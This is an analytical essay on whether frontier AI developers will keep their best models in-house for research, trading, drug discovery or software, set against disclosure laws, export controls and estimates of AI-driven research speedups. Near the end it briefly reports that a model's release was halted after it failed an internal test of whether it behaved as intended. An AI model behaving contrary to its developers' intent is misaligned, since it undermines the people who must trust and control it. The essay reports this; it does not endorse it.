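SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A developer that used an unreleased model to trade shares would not have to disclose its profits or strategy under SB 53. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

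The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models once they place a model on the EU market. These duties generally do not cover a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that a developer uses only to test research ideas would probably be exempt, but one that helps run a service for European customers might not be.

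The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it asks developers to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They also have to tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. This gives the AI Office some view of in-house use, but mainly for models the developer sells or plans to sell, because the code does not extend the Act to models that never reach the market.

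US federal policy has also focused on release. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which the government would examine the security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release. Developers could choose whether to take part. This examination would never begin for a model that its developer does not plan to release.

Ten days later the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable widely that week but had tightly limited access to the more advanced Mythos because of fears about cybersecurity. Anthropic objected that the government had not specified its security concerns, but took both models offline.

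The order also affected in-house use, because it covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could apply even when foreign staff access a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools.

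Even so, customers lost more than Anthropic did. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, including Americans, but the order as reported did not stop its American employees from using them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. If the controls had lasted a year, some of Anthropic's staff could have kept using the models while the company earned nothing from selling them. An order that banned only sales would have let all of its staff keep using them.

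## Frontier models used in-house to build better models

While the export controls lasted, some of Anthropic's staff could still use models that its customers had lost access to. Developers use such models largely to write their own software, run experiments and train new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that normally takes two to three days.

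This is close to what Google did with Borg, the system that runs its data centres. In both cases the owner uses a technology to do its own work faster or more cheaply. But Borg only made Google's computing cheaper, whereas a model that speeds up AI research also helps produce the next model, which may speed up research again.

### How far ahead the internal models have been

Developers keep every major model in-house for some time before releasing it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), they spend months testing the model's safety, measuring its abilities and refining it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition.

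Some earlier gaps were longer. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders count those ten months from November 2023, when the project was called Q*, so OpenAI probably had the finished model for less time than that. They say competition now pushes developers to release most models soon after training and testing them.

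Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, because outsiders had some idea of what it could do even though it was not on general sale. Anthropic's researchers were using the model by March 2026, and the company published test results about a month after in-house use began.

The most recent evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. A small team examined Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared. The unreleased models rule that out. Including the newest of them raises Anthropic's estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times what it used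 to be.

### How much of the work Claude does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The figure counts lines in production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

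Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the gain. Kwa assumed that researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that their output is proportional to the square root of each. If they produce eight times as much code and nothing else changes, their output rises by √8, or 2.8 times. But AI may write longer code for the same job. If the code is 1.8 times as long, the gain falls to about 2 times. Some of the new code is also barely useful, since people now ask for tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree.

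Anthropic's researchers gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

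A newer measure covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the level below full autonomy, where Claude does most of the task from a general instruction and a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

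The 26 percent is a share of the work, which may be quite different from a share of the progress. If Claude led all the routine tasks and people made the few decisions that matter most, the figure could be high while research was hardly faster. Claude also did the rating. Some of the work is done only because it takes little effort with Claude. In an earlier Anthropic survey, 27 percent of the work that Claude helped with would not otherwise have been done.

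### Can models choose good experiments?

The decisions people still make are mostly about what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing it only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

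In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models and people more fairly. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and limits but could not use AI to design experiments. They judged the models against the best expert attempt on each task.

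Each model's score measured how much chip time it saved compared with an expert. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 2.3, although the plausible range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

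The quality of the final results has improved at a steady pace, doubling every 14.6 months when measured against the experts' results and ignoring chip time. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result. They have become much faster at this, which is still very useful to a developer short of chips.

TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on, because Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers. An experiment that uses thousands of chips for weeks gives a researcher far fewer chances to learn from mistakes, and a model that is good at small experiments may be worse at large ones.

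### Whether research is faster

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the test results, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the estimate may not hold for messier work. Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

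Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the developer has a strong reason to give them more chips. Once Tadepalli counts those chips separately, AI's share falls below half. Part of this disagreement is about how to classify the added chips, since the developer would have had less reason to add them without AI. But the answer matters for in-house use, because if chips account for much of the acceleration, a developer cannot get far ahead just by keeping its model private.

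### Chips that can serve customers or run research

Large developers use their models in-house and sell access to them at the same time. Customers send text and get text back, so they never receive a copy of the model. In this respect, models are easier to sell than Google's older systems, which depended on one another and on Google's own data centres.

Chips are harder to share, because a chip that is answering a customer's question isn't running an experiment. How much this costs the developer depends on what research gains from extra chips. Kwa and Tadepalli both use a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to

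(labour)^0.55 × (chips)^0.45,

where labour includes the work done by AI.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each costing $20,000 a year, and a chip that serves customers brings in $40,000 a year. With half the chips on research, sales pay for all of them. (The example ignores salaries.)

| Chips on research | Revenue from the rest | Money needed from investors | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
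| 50,000 | $2.0 billion | None | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 1.09 |
| 75,000 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 1.20 |
| 100,000 | None | $2.0 billion | 1.37 |

If the developer stopped selling altogether, its research would be 37 percent faster, but it would need $2 billion a year from somebody else. Moving 10,000 chips from customers to research would make research 9 percent faster and cost $400 million in lost revenue. For the same $400 million, the developer could instead rent 20,000 more chips, make research 16 percent faster and keep all its customers.

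So sales help pay for a developer's research as long as it can get more chips at about the same price. When chips run short, sales leave fewer for research. Google is short of TPUs, and has said that its own needs at the frontier come first.

Better models could also change how a developer divides its chips between research and customers. If AI doubled the effective amount of research labour, research would be 46 percent faster under the formula, and an extra research chip would add 46 percent more than before. The developer would then want to move chips from customers to research, unless customers were also willing to pay about 46 percent more for the better model.

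### Selling research speed to competitors

AI Frontiers asks why a developer would give competitors "the same tools that could accelerate" its own research. Selling a frontier model is a new form of rent dissipation, because a competitor that buys the model can use it to build a better one.

Buying such a model helps a competitor less if it already has a similar one. By Greenblatt's formula, a competitor without one would do research 46 percent faster if the purchase doubled its effective labour. If its own model had already multiplied its effective labour by 1.8, the purchase would make its research only 6 percent faster.

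In early 2026 the leading developers looked more like the competitor that gains 6 percent. Stanford HAI (2026) gives their ratings on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On this kind of scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means people prefer its model about 53 percent of the time. But votes on chatbot answers might not reveal a large difference in research ability, and they don't cover models that only a developer's staff can use.

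A competitor can also learn from a model by training its own model on the answers. Buck and Anders think developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have probably relied on this a good deal. Refusing to sell to known competitors would not fully prevent it, because other customers can collect answers too.

Developers guard the knowledge of how they build models more closely than the models themselves. Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". TSMC similarly sells chips widely but does not teach other companies how to run its factories. A developer can also keep one version of a model for itself. In 2025 Google's engineers were using Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant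 that the company had trained on its own data.

### Why a leader might delay release

Buck and Anders expect developers to keep releasing models quickly in the near term, but think this could reverse if AI speeds up one developer's research enough to put it ahead. A developer confident of its lead would lose few customers by delaying a release, and could keep using the new model in-house in the meantime.

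Faster research also gives each release less time to pay for itself. Suppose it costs $100 million to test a model for the public and launch it, and the new model brings in $30 million a month more than the old one. If the next model is six months away, the release brings in an extra $180 million, which more than covers its cost. If the next model is three months away, the release brings in only $90 million, and the developer does better to skip it and launch the next one. A developer that speeds up enough may therefore leave some of its models unreleased, even if it has no wish for secrecy.

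A developer that keeps its best model in-house can still earn revenue from cheaper ones. Willison (2026) quotes data on what business customers of Ramp, a payment card company, spent on Anthropic's models in July 2026. The expensive Fable 5 accounted for 8 percent of that spending and Opus 4.8 for 28 percent, so Anthropic could have withheld Fable from those customers and kept most of their spending that month. Fable's share may understate its worth, because Anthropic had only begun restoring access on July 1, and some companies may choose a supplier for its best model but use a cheaper one for most of their work.

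The main reply is that somebody has to pay for the next model. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. Todd notes that more revenue means more money for computing power. Renaissance could do without outside investors because Medallion had little use for more than about $10 billion. AI developers have not yet reached such a limit. A developer could show a secret model to investors in private, but it would be asking for billions of dollars based on something the market had never tested. Investors might accept that for a few months, but probably not for years.

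Users also teach developers things they would not have found out alone. Buck and Anders recall that the success of ChatGPT surprised even the people who had worked on it. A developer's own staff can give plenty of feedback on programming and research, the uses that matter most for building the next model, but they are less help in finding out what an accountant or a doctor would do with a model.

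A developer also gains little by withholding a model if competitors soon have something similar. Staff change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, so people at one developer often hear what another is doing. Buck and Anders guess that, for a well-connected safety researcher, working inside a frontier company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That is only a rough guide to how long secrets last, but it is much shorter than the two years or more that most of Google's internal systems stayed ahead. Leaks could slow if a developer does most of its research with AI, because fewer people would need to know the important results. Jane Street struggled to keep the people who knew its Indian strategy from leaving, and such a developer would have fewer people to keep.

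### What the lag would show

Outsiders could partly settle this argument by tracking the lag between a developer's first regular in-house use of a model and the model's general sale. If the pressure to release is stronger, the lag should stay about as long as testing takes, perhaps one to three months, and shrink whenever a competitor launches something better. If the leading developer's lag exceeds six months and grows with its lead, while the others keep releasing promptly, that would support the view that leading developers delay release. The long lags for GPT-4 and o1 fit that view fairly well, since OpenAI's lead was larger then than it is now.

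If research speeds up, counting the months by which public models trail private ones can be misleading. At twice the old pace, research makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six. A developer could keep to its usual release schedule while its public models fell further behind its private ones, so it helps to compare the models' test scores as well as their dates.

A long lag can also have causes unrelated to competitive advantage, such as the security fears and export controls that kept Mythos 5 from most customers. Which customers get access first helps to distinguish these motives. A developer worried about hackers can give early access to companies it trusts. One protecting a research advantage would exclude other AI developers above all, and might sell everyone else a version that is poor at AI research.

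Somebody also has to know when in-house use began, and the disclosure rules do not require developers to publish that date. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to its internal systems and data, and they could record the date.

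## Frontier models used in-house to earn money in other markets

A developer that uses a model for research still expects customers to pay for the better models that result. Medallion's owners didn't need customers, because the trading profits paid for everything. A developer would follow their example if it stopped selling its best model and lived on what it earned by using the model to trade shares, find drugs or build software. No leading developer is known to do this, but two writers argued in 2026 that some soon might.

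### Two arguments for keeping the best model

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a May 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers will probably turn to using their models in-house, either with partners or by setting up new businesses inside the company. Investors will not cover developers' losses forever, and developers can hardly cut their research without falling behind. They can't raise prices much either, because customers switch easily and open-weight competitors catch up within six to twelve months. Resellers add to the pressure. The coding tool Cursor, for example, runs on several developers' models and can use data on which suggestions programmers prefer to train its own.

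The paper's main example is trading, where it claims that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. An edge worth $100 million a year to a single firm would then be worth $50 million in total to two firms, or $25 million each. Total value falls faster under this rule than in Cournot's model.

| Firms with the edge | Total value, essay's rule | Value to each | Total value, Cournot's model | Value to each |
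|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $50 million | $25 million | $89 million | $44 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $4 million | $56 million | $11 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million | $33 million | $3 million |

The essay doesn't derive its rule, but an owner does best alone in either version.

But a frontier model has many uses besides trading. A hospital that uses one to draft letters doesn't reduce the developer's trading profits. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold the model from other traders than to withhold it from everyone.

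The financial pressure has also changed since May, when the essay described both OpenAI and Anthropic as spending more cash than they took in. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to go public. It then raised $81 billion by selling shares in November. OpenAI is in a harder position. It lost $13.5 billion from operations in the latest quarter and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

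The journalist Alex Kantrowitz based his argument on the number of competitors instead. His July 2026 Big Technology article, *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, predicts that five to seven developers may end up near the frontier. If only one or two had the best models and a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several were tied, competition would push down model prices, and most of the profit would go to whoever built the best products with the models or owned the computing power.

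Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, with a narrow lead. Such a developer might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors with older models can't match. He granted that this would be very controversial. It would also probably destroy the developer's API revenue, the money other companies pay to use its models in their own programs.

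This strategy requires a lead large enough for customers to notice the difference in the finished product, but too small for the developer to charge much extra for the model itself. A lead that small may end before the new product has many users.

### What Sam Altman has said

Kantrowitz quoted a reply by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from an interview that week: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Altman added that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". In August he again warned against leaving control of AI to a few companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

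In an October interview with POLITICO, as summarized in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman called it completely unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and share out the gains. He presented this as his deepest disagreement with Anthropic. He was describing a competitor, however, and Anthropic also sells its models widely.

In a 2019 interview, before OpenAI had a commercial product, Altman sounded more relaxed about where the money would come from. He said the company had no idea how it would earn revenue, and had told investors that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The Forum essay describes a similar attitude among developers, "we will build the machine god and ask it to make money", without attributing it to anyone. Altman didn't mention keeping the system private, and the answer might have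 been to sell subscriptions, as OpenAI later did.

His recent statements commit OpenAI to broad access, but they don't specify when customers will get a model or whether they will get the best version. In the same October interview, he said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best model. He also has a commercial reason to promise access, since OpenAI depends on its customers' payments and on its investors' confidence that those payments will grow.

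### A tenth of the trading business

If a developer won a tenth of the $114 billion that non-bank trading firms took in during 2025, it would take in about $11.4 billion a year, almost as much as Citadel Securities or Hudson River Trading.

Anthropic's customers pay it that much in two months. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion that quarter, according to a source cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

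| | Revenue per quarter | Revenue per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales | $17 billion | $68 billion |
| OpenAI's sales | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| A tenth of non-bank trading | $2.9 billion | $11.4 billion |

Comparing revenue alone makes trading look worse than it is, because a successful trading firm keeps much more of each dollar than an AI developer does. Jane Street, for example, spent only about a quarter of its 2025 trading revenue on pay. Suppose the developer's trading business keeps 60 percent of its revenue after all costs, or $6.8 billion a year. Suppose too that half of Anthropic's sales revenue pays for the computing its customers use, which leaves $34 billion a year for research and everything else. If Anthropic stopped selling to customers, trading profits would replace only a fifth of that $34 billion.

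To replace all of it, the developer would need about $57 billion in trading revenue, half of what the non-bank firms made together. Jane Street's record $39.6 billion would not have been enough. The Forum essay puts the industry's revenue at about $200 billion, but a tenth of that would be $20 billion, still well short.

Anthropic would have enough capital to trade. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, about 14 times the capital in the Medallion fund. But a trading strategy can profitably use only a limited amount of capital, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Trading that earned $6.8 billion a year would take about 130 years to cover those commitments.

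A developer could instead trade while selling its model to everyone except trading firms. If 50 of those firms would each have paid $100 million a year, and half of that would have covered computing costs, the developer would give up $2.5 billion a year. That is less than the $6.8 billion it hopes to make from trading, so refusing to sell to trading firms could be profitable even though withdrawing the model from all customers would not be. This works only if no competing developer would sell those firms an equally good model.

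### Can the models trade?

The arithmetic holds only if a frontier model gives its owner an edge, and the evidence on that so far is thin and mostly negative. A spring 2026 news digest, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 Instant as ElevenLabs exceeds $500 million in revenue*, mentions trading contests in which most AI systems lost money and traded too much. In one of them, models finished in profit in only 6 of 32 results. Models have improved a great deal since then, and experts said that such systems needed better tools and data to have a chance, both of which a professional firm would supply.

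Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, spends $49,315 a day on Claude and still lost 65 percent in a quarter, according to *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026). The spending comes to about $18 million a year. In July, the hedge fund firm Citadel took over most of the fund's publicly traded shares, according to *Citadel Acquires Bulk of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Stock Portfolio* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

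This loss is weak evidence of how well Claude judges investments. The fund had bet heavily on companies that would gain from the growth of AI, and a concentrated bet can fail even when the analysis behind it is good. Any other fund could buy access to Claude, so the case also doesn't show what a private model could do.

The Forum essay predicts that developers will do best in strategies that already use language models, such as judging the tone of news or analyzing company earnings reports. Suppose a company reports higher profits but hints in a footnote that a large customer is leaving. A developer whose model catches the hint first can sell before the price falls. But if the price falls within a second, a large model that takes ten seconds to reason is too late, and a small model trained for this one task may do better. The developer would also need fast connections to the exchanges and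 years of price data, which trading firms already have.

### What Bridgewater's investors added

Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge funds, has tested how much a firm's own knowledge can add to a model. Its researchers described the results in June 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, sells the training service that Bridgewater used.

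The test covered six routine jobs, including deciding which news articles a senior investor should read and finding where the standard text in an email begins. In one example, Bridgewater's investors considered an article about President Trump's threat of new tariffs on China relevant, but not one about his insistence that Greenland was his. They made such judgments easily but found it hard to explain how.

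Frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got only about half of the answers right when their instructions just stated the task. Detailed instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*, reached 78.2 percent.

Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, on examples paired with correct answers. It first bought answers from non-experts, but many were wrong. To save its investors' time, it trained a model on those answers and asked the investors to check only the cases where the model's answer differed from the original.

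| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Best frontier model, with the best instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B after training | 84.7% |

The trained model would make about 1,530 mistakes on 10,000 documents, compared with 2,180 for the best frontier model, and its answers cost about a fourteenth as much. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* reported a similar result in August for a model that turns questions into database searches.

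The comparison favored Qwen because Bridgewater's investors decided which answers were right, and only Qwen had been trained on their decisions. The same training might have helped a frontier model more. The jobs also involve sorting documents, which is quite different from predicting prices. Developers have released stronger models since June.

Even so, the test shows why withholding a model might not stop a trading firm from competing. Bridgewater combined a model anyone could download with its investors' judgment. That judgment was its most valuable contribution, and a complementary asset that no AI developer had. Newer frontier models added little for this sort of work. GPT-5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT-5.2 but was only slightly more accurate.

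A developer could hire experienced investors. This would be easier because many people at AI developers came from trading firms, according to the Forum essay. But the developer would then be building a trading firm, which needs other things besides a good model.

### Drugs take years, but patents last

A developer that discovered drugs in-house would wait much longer for its money. A promising molecule has to pass animal tests, several rounds of human trials and a regulator's review. Together these commonly take around a decade, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

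A model can shorten the search for molecules without changing most of that. If finding a molecule takes four years and testing it takes eight, a model that cuts the search to one year still leaves a nine-year process. The cost of failure matters even more. If each set of trials costs $200 million and one drug in ten succeeds, each approved drug costs an average of $2 billion in trials, however cheaply the model found it. A model that chose molecules well enough for one in five to succeed would cut this to $1 billion, but the developer would not know for years whether its model could do that.

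But drugs have a large advantage over trading, where the profit from a short lead mostly ends when the lead does. A developer can patent a new molecule, usually for 20 years from filing. With a nine-month lead, it could find and patent many molecules, and competitors with equally good models the next year could not sell them.

Instead of running the trials itself, the developer could license a molecule to a drug company and keep the model, which would be indirect sale. Eli Lilly, for example, has already agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion to expand its work with Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. The developer would compete with specialists like Insilico, and drug discovery has not yet been the industry's main success with AI.

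Anthropic bought one small specialist, Coefficient Bio, in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) reports that the team was to join a group that makes tools for the biotech industry. On that account, Anthropic bought the company to sell more to drug makers. The price was also small for Anthropic, about two days of its third-quarter sales. The Forum essay, however, treats the purchase as a sign that in-house use is coming, and a trade article, *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026), similarly called Anthropic a biotech company "of sorts".

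### Software means competing with customers

Software is the easiest of the three markets for an AI developer to enter. The developer already employs programmers, its models write most of its code, and it can deliver a product over the internet without a regulator's approval. Kantrowitz also thinks established software companies are vulnerable because they have old products to maintain and change slowly.

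But many of those companies are the developer's customers. Suppose the makers of accounting software sell $10 billion of it a year and spend $1 billion of that on one developer's model. After paying for computing, the developer keeps $500 million. If it withholds the model and sells its own accounting software at a profit of 25 percent, it needs $2 billion of sales, or a fifth of the market, to match that $500 million. It would have to win that share while the other companies were using something worse, but they could switch to another developer's model the same day.

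A developer that competes with its customers gives up less revenue if it keeps selling them the model than if it withholds it, because it loses only the customers who leave. Some would leave to avoid financing a competitor. Other businesses had the same worry about buying robots from Amazon.

So far, developers have sold their own products while still selling their models to other companies. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Design, while OpenAI has built its Codex programming tool into a larger ChatGPT app. These products compete with some of the developers' own customers, such as Cursor. A programming tool would also be a poor way to hide a model, since a competitor could subscribe and study the answers.

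Selling models has become more competitive, which strengthens Kantrowitz's case. OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter partly by cutting prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts had cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Yet its revenue rose by $5.4 billion over the same period because customers used its models more, so lower prices reduced its growth by only about a tenth.

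### A lead of months, shared with several others

The Forum essay estimates that open-weight models take six to twelve months to catch up. This short lead helps explain why developers can't charge more, and it also limits what they could earn in-house. Jane Street's Indian strategy took about five years to become very profitable. If a developer needed even two years to build a business around one private model, anyone could download an equally good model before the business was ready.

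A developer could still keep an advantage by replacing the model before competitors caught up. If it stayed nine months ahead, its traders would always have the best model. That lead matters in markets where firms profit from being better than their rivals at that moment, as in much of trading, but less where an older model does the job well enough, as with Bridgewater's documents.

A private model's lead over open-weight models is also longer than the gap between public models suggests. If open-weight models trail the best public ones by nine months, and a developer has used its next model in-house for six, its lead over them is about 15 months. Withholding the model could lengthen the lead further, because makers of open-weight models could not train on its answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this would slow those makers down.

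Competition from the other leading developers is a more immediate problem. If one developer alone could earn $10 billion a year from an opportunity, Cournot's model would give each of seven equal developers only $625 million, or $4.4 billion together. Kantrowitz's crowded market is therefore a problem for in-house use too, because the competition that lowers the price of models would also lower profits from using them to trade. Profits from patented drugs, or from products that differ from one another, would hold up better.

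### In-house trading is only a rumour

The Forum essay repeats an unconfirmed rumour that Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, uses its own models to trade. As of August 2026 the company had published no model and sold no product (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*), so outsiders could wonder where its money came from. Investors are a simpler explanation than trading, since Nvidia alone had reportedly put in $5 billion.

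The essay also mentions that developers work with trading firms, but this work counts as a sale unless the developer takes a share of the profits. Trading would be especially awkward for Anthropic because Jane Street, a trading firm, is one of its shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both looking for new revenue, and their public plans depend on people outside the company. OpenAI is expanding in advertising, which needs a large audience, and sees opportunities in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan centred on using AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If Anthropic moved chips and researchers to a trading business, it could not use them to improve its AI.

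Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it would also find a large trading business hard to hide, because its quarterly accounts would have to reflect the profits even if they revealed nothing about the trades. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In deciding whether to trade in-house, its directors would have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty does not forbid in-house trading.

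A developer that cannot safely sell a model would lose no sales by using it in-house to trade or find drugs. It has already paid to train the model, so the main cost would be the chips. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that their most advanced internal models are too powerful to release, according to an Axios report covered in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026). But whatever makes a model unsafe to sell may also make it unsafe to use in-house. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because the model failed an internal test of whether it behaved as intended, and few companies would want to let a model like that trade with their money.
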